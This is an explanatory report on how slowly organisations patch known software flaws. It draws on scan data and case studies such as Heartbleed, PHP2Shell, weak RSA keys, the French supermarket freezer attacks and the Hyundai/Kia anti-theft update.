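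Administrators then usually try the patch on a few machines first, because it may stop some other program from working. Kandek recommended doing this routinely by dividing machines into a fast group and a slow group. The fast group gets each patch at once, so the people who look after the slow group can learn about any problems before they install it.

On an important server, the next step is to get the people who depend on it to agree to a time when it can restart, often in a fixed maintenance window. If the window is every four weeks, a patch that arrives at a random moment will wait two weeks on average. Missing one window, as the hospital in the invented example did, adds another four weeks.

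Older evidence suggests that release schedules affect how fast organisations patch. Nappa and colleagues review a study by Ramos, which used 30 million Qualys scans and found that the number of vulnerable machines generally halved in 20 to 30 days, but fell more slowly when makers released fixes outside a regular schedule. For some of those fixes, the number did not fall at all. Effort alone would not explain this difference. If it did, administrators would install unexpected patches at least as fast as scheduled ones, and faster if they took the surprise as a sign of urgency.

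Unclear ownership can delay all of these steps. In many companies the security team finds the flaw, another team runs the server, and a business department decides whether the server can go offline. Qualys observes that security teams rarely own the enterprise systems that attackers now favour. They can send reminders but depend on other teams to install the patch.

Delays also occur when there is no patch to test. Verizon looked at weak passwords and excessive permissions in the cloud accounts of companies' suppliers, and found that the suppliers took almost eight months to resolve half of these problems. They could fix them by changing a setting, without waiting for a software maker. Narrowing someone's permissions can interrupt their work, but a delay of almost eight months is hard to explain on technical grounds.

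Qualys blames the long tail of slow repairs on maintenance windows, old systems, unclear ownership and a lack of automation. How much each cause contributes is unknown, because scan records contain dates but not the reasons for delays. The slow repair of network equipment is consistent with owners being reluctant to interrupt it, but also with nobody being sure who is responsible for the repair.

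### Is there a "speed of light" for patching?

Verizon's report suggests that the survival curves may be a first measurement of the "speed of light" for fixing flaws, a theoretical limit on how fast it can be done. Organisations "at their very best" fix only 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week after detection, according to the report, as quoted by runZero (2026). Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, went further at its launch. "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore. It's impossible," he said, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*.

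In each of the four years, Qualys customers fixed between 37% and 42% of instances within a week of a scan first finding the flaw. That share barely changed even though the number of instances grew almost eightfold and companies bought new tools. (Verizon's figure of 30–40% fits better if the week is counted from the day CISA lists the flaw.)

But a steady average is weak evidence of a limit. The Qualys figure pools every customer and every kind of machine. The curves don't separate the best organisations from the rest, so "at their very best" can only refer to the best year. Some organisations are much faster than the average on some products. For the SonicWall flaw, Tenable found an average repair time of six days in engineering companies.

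The rest of the curve doesn't look like a fixed limit either. The share of instances still open after 28 days fell from 45% to 27%, then rose to 35%. Customers hadn't reached a maximum amount of work, since they closed 480 million instances in the last year, up from 285 million the year before, while the number of organisations in the data grew only modestly.

Maintenance schedules offer a more ordinary explanation. Suppose a company divides its servers into four groups and updates one group each week. A quarter of the servers will get any new patch in the first week, even if the number of flaws doubles, because one session can install all the waiting patches. If the company also has some laptops that update within days, the first-week share across all its machines could easily settle near 40%. Managers could choose a faster schedule, but it would mean more interruptions and less testing.

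In the Qualys data, 15% of vulnerable machines had been fixed by the time CISA listed the flaw. Abbasi (2026), in *Threat Research Report*, describes this as 15% of organisations and presents them as proof that defenders can close the gap. The figure doesn't identify a group of well-run companies, since the same company may patch its laptops early and its routers late. Machines fixed before the listing may also have been fixed slowly. If CISA lists a flaw four months after the patch is released, a machine patched after three months counts as early.

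Qualys's data show that organisations do a good deal of patching without waiting for CISA's warning, which counts against the idea of a universal limit. Qualys says the early fixes were deliberate, made by organisations that predicted which flaws attackers would use. Some surely were, but the data don't separate them from routine monthly updates, so they don't show that prediction or automation made the difference.

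The companies that accept the idea disagree about what to do next. Qualys treats the limit as one on patching run by people and recommends automation. Pinto wants organisations to give attackers less to reach, for instance by dividing their networks into separate zones, as IT Brew reports. Tod Beardsley of runZero concludes that companies need an up-to-date picture of their exposed machines so that they can choose which flaws to fix first. Qualys sells automated remediation and runZero sells tools for finding exposed machines, so both have a commercial interest in what they recommend, though that doesn't make their advice wrong.

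Beardsley, who led the vulnerability response section at CISA until 2025, thinks even many of the best security teams would find it nearly impossible to fix every affected machine within a week of finding a known-exploited flaw. The measurements support this. SpoolFool was among the fastest-patched flaws in the Qualys table, with half of its instances closed within 13 days, but the mean was 62 days because the slowest machines took so long.

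## How the internet responds to a single well-known flaw

Company averages combine hundreds of flaws, most of them little known outside the security trade. Occasionally a flaw makes the news, and most people who run affected servers learn of it within days. If ignorance were the main reason for slow patching, these flaws should disappear quickly. Researchers scanned the internet while owners were still fixing three such flaws: the predictable keys that Debian computers produced until 2008, Heartbleed in 2014 and PHP2Shell in October 2026.

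### Debian's predictable keys

A secure website has a pair of keys. It sends the public key to every visitor and keeps the private key secret. Anyone who gets the private key can impersonate the site. The keys are safe only if the computer generates them from random numbers that nobody can guess.

In 2006 a developer at Debian, which distributes a version of Linux, removed some code from Debian's copy of OpenSSL, an encryption library that many web servers use. A debugging tool had flagged the code, but that code supplied almost all of the randomness used to generate keys. After the change, the only input that varied was the number the operating system gave to the running program, which had at most 32,768 possible values. For a given type of computer and key size, an attacker could generate every possible key pair in advance and look up the private key of any affected site. Debian announced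 the flaw and released a patch on 13 May 2008. Ubuntu and other systems built on Debian had the same flaw.

Researchers could measure this flaw from outside with unusual accuracy, because every server shows its public key, which they could compare with the complete list of weak keys. Yilek, Rescorla and colleagues (2009), in *When Private Keys Are Public*, contacted more than 50,000 web servers every day, starting four days after the announcement, and found weak keys on 751 of them. Almost six months later, 30% of the servers that had been vulnerable on day four still were.

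If owners had replaced their keys at a constant rate, that would mean a half-life of about 100 days. In the same year, Kandek found a half-life of about 30 days for critical flaws at Qualys customers. Owners were still replacing keys six months after the announcement. The curve was much flatter than the one Yilek and colleagues had expected, which was a short burst of repairs followed by a slow phase.

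The late start of the scans explains part of this, since the 751 servers exclude any fixed in the first four days. But the repair also took more work than an ordinary patch. Debian's patch stopped a computer from making more weak keys but didn't replace those already in use. A website's owner had to generate a new key pair and then obtain a new certificate, a file in which an organisation called a certificate authority vouches that a public key belongs to a particular site. An administrator who only installed the patch could easily believe, mistakenly, that the server was safe.

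Certificate authorities made the problem worse. Yilek and colleagues found them still issuing certificates for weak keys long after the disclosure, even though they could have checked every request against a list of those keys. Four years after the disclosure, *Mining Your Ps and Qs* (Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues, 2012) reported a scan of the whole internet that found tens of thousands of machines still using Debian's weak keys for remote login.

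### Heartbleed

The next emergency was also a flaw in OpenSSL. A computer can check that an encrypted connection is still open by sending the other computer a short message and asking for it back. Vulnerable versions of OpenSSL didn't check whether the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send almost nothing, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, which could include passwords or even the site's private key. When Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, challenged the public to steal the private key of a test server, people succeeded within a day.

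OpenSSL's developers disclosed Heartbleed and released a patch on 7 April 2014, two years after the first release that contained the flaw. Durumeric, Li and colleagues began scanning two days later for *The Matter of Heartbleed* (2014). They repeatedly tested the million most popular websites and a sample of all internet addresses. They sent an empty message, which vulnerable servers answered and patched ones ignored, so they could identify vulnerable servers without reading anyone's data.

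They estimated that between 24% and 55% of the popular sites offering encrypted connections were vulnerable at disclosure. The range is wide because nobody had scanned before then. Two days later, about 11% were still vulnerable, so owners had fixed between half and four fifths of the vulnerable sites, far faster than anything in the Qualys averages. The hundred most popular sites were all safe by then.

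The share of vulnerable sites fell to about 3% in the first two weeks and was still about 3% almost two months after the disclosure. Between day two and the end of the second week, it halved about every six days. If it had kept falling at that rate, only about 0.03% of sites would have been vulnerable after two months.

The plateau was at roughly 5–13% of the original vulnerable population. That is close to the 5–10% at which Kandek's curves levelled off in 2008, although those curves mostly describe machines inside companies and flaws with much less publicity. Years later, in January 2017, Shodan still counted almost 200,000 services vulnerable to Heartbleed.

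Even these figures overstate the response, because they only cover patching. An attacker might already have stolen a site's private key, and a patch can't make a stolen key secret again. To be safe, owners also had to create a new key, get a certificate for it and ask the certificate authority to revoke the old certificate so that browsers would reject it. Otherwise a thief could keep impersonating the site until the old certificate expired, perhaps years later.

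*Analysis of SSL Certificate Reissues and Revocations in the Wake of Heartbleed* (Zhang, Choffnes and colleagues, 2014) examined six months of certificates from the million most popular sites. Three weeks after Heartbleed was disclosed, more than 73% of the vulnerable certificates had not been replaced and more than 87% had not been revoked. Revocations also dropped sharply at weekends, even right after the disclosure.

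Durumeric and colleagues found an even lower share of replacements. Of the sites that were vulnerable in their scans, 73% installed the patch but only 10% replaced their certificate. Their scans missed sites patched in the first two days, whose owners were probably the most likely to replace a certificate. Among the owners who got a new certificate, 14% reused the old private key, which gave no protection against anyone who had stolen it. Only about 9% of the vulnerable sites therefore got a new key.

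The slow replacement of keys resembles what happened after the Debian flaw in 2008. With a half-life of 100 days, owners would replace about 14% of keys in three weeks, which falls between the two Heartbleed estimates. Heartbleed was far more famous and owners patched it far faster, but they don't seem to have replaced their keys much faster.

### PHP2Shell

PHP is a programming language used on the servers behind a large share of the world's websites. PHP2Shell is the nickname for two flaws in PHP that let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. According to Censys' *Oct 21 Advisory* (2026), every PHP installation that answers web requests is at risk.

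In 2024, a developer noticed the first signs of one of the flaws, but work on a fix stalled for months, according to a PHP Foundation account summarised by David (2026) in *Check Your PHP Version*. In August 2026, AI-assisted research showed how serious the flaw was. Tom's Hardware's *Lack of staff and funding likely led to the recent PHP security* reports that the project has only one full-time employee.

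According to VirusTotal (2026), a service for analysing suspicious files, the PHP security team announced on 20 October that it would publish an emergency release at 14:00 UTC the next day. The release fixed the flaws in the four versions of PHP that the project still supports, 8.2 to 8.5. Versions 8.1 and older got no official fix.

*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first exploitation attempts to 17 October, three days before the public notice. Cloudflare saw thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the flaws became public and tens of thousands in the following 45 minutes (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*). The count reached hundreds of thousands within two hours and millions by the next morning. Taken at face value, these round numbers imply that the hourly rate rose roughly a hundredfold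 as soon as the flaws were public.

Some operators disconnected their systems. Constantin reports that banks and airlines in Japan took services offline, and Censys' *PHP2Shell*, a briefing on the emergency, mentions that government agencies across Europe did the same with their websites. Visitors can't use a disconnected website, but its owner has time to upgrade and test it without exposing the flaw to attackers.

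#### Millions of attempts, few successes

The huge number of attempts was weak evidence of a disaster, because an attempt is only a request that looks like an attack. It may come from someone testing a program that doesn't work, or reach a server that already has the patch. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan told reporters on 22 October that they had seen no successful attacks. Thomas Caspers, vice-president of the German cybersecurity agency, BSI, said BSI had expected attackers to move much faster.

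The next day, Kovacs (2026) reported in *Mirai Botnet Operators Join PHP2Shell Attacks as ASLR Bypass Exploits Emerge* that criminals who control a network of hijacked devices had joined the attacks. Researchers had also found a way around a standard defence that places a program's data at unpredictable positions in memory. There was still no confirmed successful attack. The security company Palo Alto Networks linked PHP2Shell to an attack on a European government agency that day, but withdrew the claim two days later because it couldn't confirm how the attackers had got in.

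The first solid evidence that attacks had succeeded came from decoys. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* reports that, as of 26 October, Adel Karimi, a researcher at the AI company Perplexity, had put unpatched PHP servers online and recorded 35 cases in which a request gave an attacker control. Karimi had configured the servers to make the attack easier, so these cases prove that outsiders had a working exploit, but not that it would work on an ordinary website.

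Meanwhile, attempts were increasing. The Delft Threat Intelligence Lab, which runs decoys of its own, had received more than 50,000 requests from over 600 addresses by that morning, including more than 5,100 in one hour. Of those addresses, 171 had moved from probing to sending code. But SC Media UK knew of no public report of a successful attack on a real organisation, and several security companies agreed that mass exploitation had not begun. Some attacks may still have succeeded, because organisations don't always notice or report break-ins.

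At least two companies, Calif and Trail of Bits, had working exploits and kept them private. Sanabria, a security analyst writing in the second week, thought that none of the published exploits worked and that defenders had been lucky. Trail of Bits said its exploit worked against ordinary configurations, which suggests that others failed for lack of skill and that a more capable attacker or tool could succeed.

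#### Following the repairs

Censys publicly tracks the repairs by counting the internet-facing services that report a vulnerable version of PHP. It updates the current day's figure every hour and breaks the total down by country, network and version. For each supported version, it also shows how many releases behind the remaining services are. The owner of a server that was one release behind on 21 October probably updates regularly, while the owner of one that was six behind had already missed several updates.

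Version numbers can mislead here, as they did for OpenSSH. Ubuntu 22.04, for example, comes with PHP 8.1, so a server can report a version with no official fix and still be safe because Ubuntu backported one. Other servers don't report a version, so Censys lets readers include or exclude them. The count also falls when owners take websites offline without upgrading them.

Old versions are likely to matter more for PHP2Shell than for Heartbleed. WordPress, the most widely used program for running websites, is written in PHP. Some months before the emergency, Censys' *Why Are WordPress Sites Still Running EOL PHP?* found that more than 70% of publicly reachable copies of WordPress were running outdated versions of PHP, and only 14% had the latest WordPress patch. An owner whose PHP version no longer gets fixes has to upgrade to a newer one, which can break a theme or plug-in. Owners who upgrade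 only to 8.2 will have to upgrade again soon, because the PHP project plans to stop supporting that version at the end of 2026.

On the other hand, repairs can be very fast where many sites share a server. In June 2026 Censys counted 59 million WordPress sites and other web addresses on one million internet addresses. By upgrading one shared server, a hosting company can protect dozens of customers, even if they have never heard of PHP2Shell. The number of vulnerable websites can therefore fall much faster than the number of vulnerable servers, and the two counts can differ sharply even on the same day.

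PHP also runs on devices that people don't usually think of as web servers. Sanabria lists old home routers, network storage boxes and the control panels of company appliances. Their owners can't install the PHP project's release themselves and have to wait for an update from the manufacturer, which may no longer issue them. Sanabria considers these devices low-risk as long as they aren't reachable from untrusted networks, and recommends fixing public websites first.

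### A fast start and a plateau

The scans of Debian keys and Heartbleed can be compared by the share of the repairs needed at the start that owners had not yet made.

| Repair | Time since disclosure | Share still to be made |
|---|---|---|
| Heartbleed: install the patch | 2 days | 20–46% |
| Heartbleed: install the patch | About 2 weeks | 5–13% |
| Heartbleed: install the patch | Almost 2 months | 5–13% |
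| Heartbleed: replace the certificate | 3 weeks | 73% |
| Heartbleed: revoke the old certificate | 3 weeks | 87% |
| Debian: replace the weak key | Almost 6 months | 30% of those left on day 4 |

Patching for Heartbleed shows the typical curve most clearly, with most repairs in the first days and hardly any after the second week. The mix of fast and slow groups described earlier would produce this curve. The Debian curve has no visible fast phase, partly because the researchers missed the first four days. For both flaws, many systems stayed vulnerable long after anyone who followed the news must have known about the problem.

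Publicity probably explains much of why so many servers were patched soon after Heartbleed was disclosed. Rescorla (2003), in *Security Holes... Who Cares?*, provides a rough comparison by tracking servers vulnerable to an earlier OpenSSL flaw, disclosed in July 2002. Two weeks after disclosure, more than two thirds were still vulnerable, compared with 5–13% for Heartbleed. By 2014 administrators also had better tools for installing updates, and large companies ran more of the web's servers, so press coverage was not the only difference. But it is hard to imagine so many owners acting within two days on a routine security notice.

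Publicity also helps security teams get approval for fixes inside their organisations. A team that has asked for months to restart a server may get permission in an afternoon once the chief executive has seen the flaw on television. Sanabria hoped that the "hype" around PHP2Shell had won security teams the support they needed to patch critical systems.

This pressure does much less for the remaining systems, because news coverage fades within a week or two and some servers are still hard to upgrade after that. The certificate figures also suggest that publicity works best for an instruction simple enough to fit in a headline, such as "install the patch". Many people who followed that instruction didn't take the less familiar steps that came afterwards.

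Attacks can prompt owners to fix a flaw they ignored when it was announced. In September 2002, about six weeks after the OpenSSL disclosure, a self-spreading program called Slapper began breaking into unpatched servers. Rescorla saw a second wave of patching, though Slapper had already broken into many of the servers by then. Many of the owners who had ignored the announcement were evidently able to install the patch. When patching levels off, some of the remaining owners may therefore need only a stronger reason to act.

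### Telling owners directly

An email about a specific machine might have a similar effect without the damage. Li (2019) points out in *Remedying Security Concerns at an Internet Scale* that news reports often fail when administrators don't realise that their own machines are affected. Researchers who scan the internet already have a list of vulnerable addresses, and several teams have tested whether writing to the owners speeds up repairs.

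The largest effect came from the Heartbleed study. About three weeks after the disclosure, when patching of popular sites had levelled off, Durumeric and colleagues looked up the registered contacts for networks with about 150,000 vulnerable machines. They divided the contacts at random and emailed one group immediately and the other a little over a week later. By then, the notified group had patched 39.5% of its machines and the control group 26.8%, so notification increased patching by nearly half.

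The control group's 26.8% looks surprisingly high for a plateau, perhaps because this trial covered machines across the internet, whereas the flat curve describes the million most popular websites. Internet addresses also change hands, so a vulnerable machine can disappear from an address without being repaired. That would raise the figures for both groups, so the difference between them is the best measure of the emails' effect.

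Li, Durumeric and colleagues (2016), in *You've Got Vulnerability*, then tested which messages work best. They chose problems that had received much less publicity than Heartbleed:

- industrial control systems that anyone on the internet could reach
- services that a firewall blocked on older internet addresses but not on the newer IPv6 ones
- servers that attackers could use to magnify floods of traffic aimed at someone else

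The researchers varied the recipient, the language and the amount of detail. Writing directly to the network's registered contact, with full details in the email itself, worked best. An additional 11% of contacts took action compared with a control group that got no message. However, most contacts did nothing, and many who acted fixed only some of their machines. Reminders made no further difference.

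In *Hey, You Have a Problem*, Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues (2016) tried to warn the owners of more than 44,000 vulnerable websites, again with a control group. Notified sites were repaired only slightly more often, and 74.5% of the websites were still exploitable after a month. The more basic problem was reaching anyone, since only 2,064 of the 35,832 reports sent (5.8%) demonstrably did. When the owner of a vulnerable site did read a report, the chance of a repair was about 40%. Multiplying the two rates gives about 2.3 repairs per hundred reports sent, and some of those owners would have fixed their sites anyway.

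The small overall effect is therefore weak evidence of how owners respond to a warning they have read. Most owners never saw the warning, because the published address didn't exist, nobody checked it, or a spam filter removed the message. A hosting company may also receive the warning and not pass it on to the customer who runs the website.

Google has a more reliable way to reach some owners, because many register their websites with it to see how they appear in search results. *Remedying Web Hijacking*, another study by Li and colleagues (2016), examined 760,935 website hijackings. Direct messages to owners increased the likelihood of a clean-up by more than 50% and shortened infections by at least 62%. The researchers did not assign the messages at random, and owners who register with Google are probably more attentive than others, so some of the difference would exist without any message.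 These owners also had an urgent reason to act, since Google was warning visitors away from their sites. Even so, a sizeable fraction removed the attacker's files without fixing the flaw that had let the attacker in, and more than 12% of sites were hijacked again within 30 days.

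## Keys, controllers, cars and other things that are hard to patch

Some systems stay vulnerable even after the headlines and warning emails, and more staff and better tools would do little to fix them. In the mixture model fitted to the Qualys data, doubling the speed of every repair cuts the share of instances still open after four weeks from 35% to about 24%, but cuts the share still open after a year only from 9% to 8%. Many of these remaining systems can't be fixed by ordinary patching, because no patch exists, nobody can restart the machine, or the repair takes more than new software.

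### Software past its supported life

Makers eventually stop releasing patches for old versions of a program, which are then said to have reached end of life. Arakas, Pallis and colleagues (2026), in *The Last of the Apaches*, used Censys scans to count internet-facing servers running end-of-life versions of six popular programs. In January 2026 they found more than 6 million among 44.3 million servers, or roughly one in seven.

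| Program | Purpose | Unsupported servers, October 2024 | Unsupported servers, January 2026 | Share of the program's servers, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHP | Runs code behind websites | 2.48 million | 1.97 million | 61% |
| Nginx | Web server | 4.27 million | 3.56 million | 17% |
| MariaDB | Database | 237,000 | 202,000 | 17% |
| Apache | Web server | 666,000 | 543,000 | 5% |
| MySQL | Database | 47,000 | 31,000 | 1% |
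| Squid | Keeps copies of web pages | 854 | 3,033 | 0.06% |

At the rates in the table, the number of unsupported PHP servers would take almost four years to halve, and the number of unsupported Nginx servers almost five. These are net figures, because a new group of servers joins the count whenever a version reaches its end of life. PHP 8.1 did so in December 2025, for example, and the PHP count was 7% higher in January than in September. (The Apache count rose by 22% over the same months, although Apache's makers had not retired a version for years, so changes in the scans probably explain some of the movement.)

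The counts of unsupported servers are too low in some ways and too high in others. Arakas and colleagues' list lacked several outdated Nginx versions, so they estimate that they missed about 3 million servers. They also treated every server that didn't reveal its version as supported. On the other hand, some of the servers they counted as unsupported are decoys, and others get backported fixes from their Linux distributor. Ubuntu offers five extra years of patches to owners who switch the service on, and a scan can't show who has. But about 10% of the unsupported Ubuntu systems were too old even for those extra patches.

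Arakas and colleagues also checked the outdated versions against lists of known flaws. All of the outdated Apache servers ran a version with at least one serious flaw, compared with 4.5% of the outdated PHP servers. In October, though, PHP2Shell left the old PHP versions open to attack with no official fix.

An administrator who installs every update on the day it comes out can still be running an unsupported version of PHP, because moving to a supported version is a separate job that can break existing code. Renting a server from a large cloud company doesn't prevent this, since the customer usually chooses the software. In September 2025, 61% of the PHP servers in Amazon's largest network ran an unsupported version, compared with an average of 54% across all networks.

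### Industrial controllers and embedded devices

Factories, power stations and large buildings use controllers, small computers that run equipment such as pumps and freezers. Installing a patch often means restarting the controller, which stops that equipment. A plant that shuts down for maintenance once a year will install the average patch six months after its release, even if it never skips one. Engineers also have to check that the equipment still behaves as before, because a mistake can damage machinery or injure people.

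*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* (Hastings, Fried and Heninger, 2016) contains one of the few direct measurements of patching in industry. It covers the mGuard, a security device for industrial networks made by Innominate. Some mGuards had encryption keys that were easy to break, and Innominate published a warning in June 2012. The researchers found 561 internet addresses where an mGuard had used a weak key at some point up to 2016. At three of them, a sound key later replaced the weak one. At two others, a weak key replaced a sound one, and one address switched back and forth. Some owners may have installed the update but kept the old key, which would have left them just as exposed.

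Bitsight's *2026 Global State of ICS/OT Exposure* (2026) reports that the number of industrial systems anyone on the internet can reach is flat, with slow growth among devices that use newer ways of communicating. Attackers used to need specialised knowledge of this equipment, which gave it some protection, but that protection is weakening. IC3's *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), a US government advisory from August, warns that attackers are using AI and public information to write exploit scripts for a common family of Siemens controllers.

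#### The French freezers

The Danish company Danfoss makes controllers for supermarket fridges and freezers. Staff can operate the controllers through a web page called StoreView. In 2025 Danfoss patched three flaws in one of its models, the last two in August. A year later a researcher at Claroty, an industrial security company, showed that an attacker could combine two of the three flaws to turn off the cooling and fake the temperature readings.

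On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers switched refrigeration controllers to defrost in about 700 supermarkets in France, according to IntelFusions' *Over 5,000 fridge systems still exposed after store attacks* (2026). Danfoss said most of the affected controllers were either old models that no longer got security updates or newer ones with outdated software. How the attackers got in was still unconfirmed in early November, and unchanged factory passwords were another possible route. Sekoia's *The Cold Chain on Fire*, which drew on decoy controllers, attributes the attacks to unpatched Danfoss equipment.

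On the day of the attack, 74% of the StoreView pages that Censys could see in France ran a version older than the first to fix all three flaws, according to *France* (Poireault, 2026). If all the pages were vulnerable in August 2025, the vulnerable share had a half-life of nearly three years.

Three days later, most of those pages had disappeared from the internet. Censys counted 1,825 in France on 11 October, 1,781 on 12 October and 537 on 14 October, a fall of 71%. Almost all of the fall came after CERT-FR, the French government's computer emergency team, issued an alert on 12 October. *Incident de sécurité ciblant les Danfoss série AK-SM et AK-SC* (2026) told operators to disconnect the controllers or restrict access to them, and mentioned patches only as a later step for controllers that might already have been hacked.

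Operators evidently took that advice and disconnected their controllers instead of patching them. Censys sorted the pages into those with all three flaws, those with two and those with none, and each group shrank by about 70%. Even operators with up-to-date software went offline. If operators had patched their controllers and left them online, the group with none of the flaws would have grown as a share of the total. Some of the missing controllers may be behind a firewall that admits only trusted addresses, because a controller behind one would look the same in a scan as one that is offline.

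An attacker who gets into a shop's network by another route can still exploit the flaws in the disconnected controllers. The controllers also become reachable from the internet again if someone reconnects them, for example so that a contractor can do maintenance remotely. But disconnecting them stopped attacks from the open internet within days, after patches had been available for 14 months without stopping them.

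Operators outside France read the same news and did much less. The number of visible StoreView pages in their countries fell by 17%, from 1,166 to 966. (Poireault dates the 966 figure to 11 October, but subtracting the French pages from that day's worldwide total gives 1,166.) On the night of 1 November, a second wave of attacks hit shops across Europe. DomainTools Investigations' *European Refrigeration Systems Cyber Sabotage* (2026) lists Belgium and Romania among the affected countries. Three weeks earlier, 76% of the StoreView pages in Belgium and 80% of those in Romania had been running unpatched versions.

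Some devices stayed exposed even in France. Unit 42, the research team of Palo Alto Networks, counted exposed devices from all the manufacturers named in official warnings. It found 1,853 in France in the first half of October, 558 in the second half and 316 in the first six days of November, when more than 5,000 were still reachable across all countries. The last period is shorter, so the final drop looks bigger than it was. Decoys make a drop look smaller, because researchers have no reason to take them offline after an attack. Bitsight's *Supermarket refrigeration cyberattacks* (2026) warns that decoys inflated the counts of exposed Danfoss controllers, so the share of real controllers that disappeared may have been higher than 71%.

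### Weak and short RSA keys

RSA is a widely used kind of encryption. An RSA public key contains a large number, N, made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor N, or split it back into those primes, can calculate the private key. Factoring N takes far too much computing to be practical unless the computer chose the primes badly or the key is too short.

#### Keys that share a prime

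Suppose two devices have the keys 77 and 91. Both are multiples of 7, and Euclid's algorithm finds that common factor without factoring either number. Dividing each key by 7 then gives the other primes, 11 and 13. The same method takes less than a second on a pair of real keys that share a prime, even though they have hundreds of digits.

In February 2012 two research teams announced that they had found the private keys of 0.5% of the internet's secure web servers. Most of these were routers, firewalls and similar devices that had created their keys when first switched on, before they had gathered any randomness. Different devices therefore picked the same first prime, which let the teams work out the private keys by comparing public ones. One of the teams notified 37 makers about weak RSA keys, and five published a security advisory.

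Hastings and colleagues followed what happened over the next four years. They collected 81 million RSA keys from internet scans, compared them all with each other in 86 minutes on a computer cluster, and broke 313,330. The number of vulnerable devices rose for years after the announcement, and about 60,000 were still online in April 2016.

The firewall maker Juniper published a bulletin and a fix within months, yet the number of vulnerable Juniper devices kept growing for two more years. Of about 34,000 addresses that ever had a weak Juniper key, 1,100 changed from a weak key to a sound one and 1,200 changed the other way. Because internet addresses pass from one device to another, one would expect changes of this size in both directions if hardly anybody patched.

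The largest drop in weak keys came in April 2014, just after the disclosure of Heartbleed, an unrelated flaw. Almost 30,000 Juniper devices disappeared from the scans, more than 9,000 of them with weak keys. Juniper said the models with weak keys didn't have the Heartbleed flaw. Their owners may have taken them offline as a precaution, and some Juniper firewalls reportedly crashed when scanned for Heartbleed.

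Internet scans also miss most devices, because their management pages aren't public. *Detecting Weak Keys in Manufacturing Certificates* (2023) examined about 226 million device certificates from 12 years of one manufacturer's production and found millions of devices whose RSA keys had too little randomness.

Replacing a weak key also fails to protect some of the data sent before the replacement. About three quarters of the vulnerable devices in the 2016 scan supported only an older way of setting up encrypted connections. An attacker who has recorded traffic to such a device can decrypt it once the key can be broken, even if the owner has since replaced the key.

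#### Keys that are too short

Researchers first factored a 512-bit RSA key in 1999, using a large collection of computers. By 2015, a non-expert could break one in under four hours for $75 on computers rented from Amazon, using existing software that Valenta, Cohney and colleagues had adapted for *Factoring as a Service* (2016). They found 512-bit keys still in use on websites, mail servers and remote-login servers some 16 years after the first was factored.

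The work needed to factor a longer key with the best general method known in 2016, the number field sieve, grows roughly as

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

The formula leaves out a correction that matters in practice, so it is good only for rough comparisons. By this measure, a 1024-bit key takes about 7 million times as much work to break as a 512-bit key, and a 2048-bit key takes about a billion times as much as a 1024-bit key.

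The public factoring record stood at 829 bits from 2020 until September 2026, when it was broken twice in 16 days. Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number on 3 September using its coding agent, Devin. Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number on 19 September using Claude. According to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026), the agents adapted existing open-source software to graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. They needed no new mathematics, so other organisations with similar hardware could do the same.

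By the formula, a 1024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as the 896-bit number. That is expensive for a criminal who wants to attack one home router, but Weis thinks it is within reach of many organisations that have data centres full of graphics processors. The keys most at risk are therefore those that protect something valuable or many systems at once. For example, Hastings and colleagues found that Internet Rimon, an Israeli internet provider that filters content for its customers, had put the same 1024-bit key into the certificates of devices at 922 addresses.

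Ordinary websites stopped using 1024-bit keys long ago. The CA/Browser Forum, in which browser makers and certificate authorities set common rules, barred them from certificates that remained valid after 2013. These keys have lasted longer where browsers don't check them. Mail servers sign outgoing messages so that the recipient's server can detect forgeries. The 2018 standard for those signatures, RFC 8301, recommends 2048-bit keys but still accepts 1024-bit ones. Short keys also persist in old routers, printers and building controllers, which create their own certificates without an authority's approval. The software on these devices may not offer longer keys.

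### Hyundai and Kia cars

Most modern cars have an immobiliser, which stops the engine from starting unless it detects a chip in the right key. In the United States, immobilisers were standard on only 17% of Hyundai and Kia models from 2011, compared with 92% of other brands' models, and the two companies didn't include them on every model until 2023. In 2021 and 2022, social media videos showed how to start the unprotected cars without a key. By the second half of 2023, insurance claims for thefts of Hyundais and Kias were more than 11 times as frequent as in early 2020, according to *Anti-theft software tamps down viral theft trend targeting Hyundai, Kia vehicles* (2024) by IIHS, a research institute funded by insurers. Elmwood Park's *Hyundai and Kia Thefts* (2023), a local government notice in Wisconsin, links the trend to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths.

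The companies began offering a free software update in February 2023. An updated car starts only with the key in the ignition, and its alarm sounds for a minute instead of 30 seconds. Owners had to take the car to a dealer. Some of the unprotected cars couldn't get the update because they lacked the alarm system it relies on.

The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Reductions in Hyundai and Kia comprehensive losses* (2025) reports that 30% of the eligible Hyundais in the insurers' database had the update by December 2023, and 41% had it a year later. Uptake slowed from 30 percentage points in the first year to 11 in the second, like a software survival curve that flattens out. The manufacturers put the figure at about 60% in July 2024. The institute's list may include cars that owners had already scrapped, which would explain some of the difference. KTVZ's *After a rash of stolen cars, Hyundai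 and Kia’s new anti-theft software* reports that more than 2 million cars had the update by August 2024.

The update partly worked. In 2023 and 2024, theft claims were 46% less frequent for updated cars than for eligible cars without the update, and thefts of the whole car were 52% less frequent. The comparison adjusts for model, location and the driver's age, but owners who get the update from a dealer may also be more careful about where they park. The protection turns on only if the driver locks the car with the remote, and many people use the button on the door. Vandalism claims were 50% more frequent for updated cars, probably because thieves broke in before discovering that the car wouldn't start.

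Thefts then fell by far more than the update alone could explain. A 46% cut in thefts on 41% of the cars would have lowered the total by about 19%, or by 28% if 60% of the cars had the update, as the manufacturers reported. Theft claims for eligible Hyundais fell by 71% between the peak in mid-2023 and December 2024, and claims for cars without the update fell as well. The institute suggests that thieves were losing interest in both makes, partly because they had heard about the update. But eligible Hyundais still had nearly 11 claims per thousand cars a year, compared with fewer than three for the average car of the same age.

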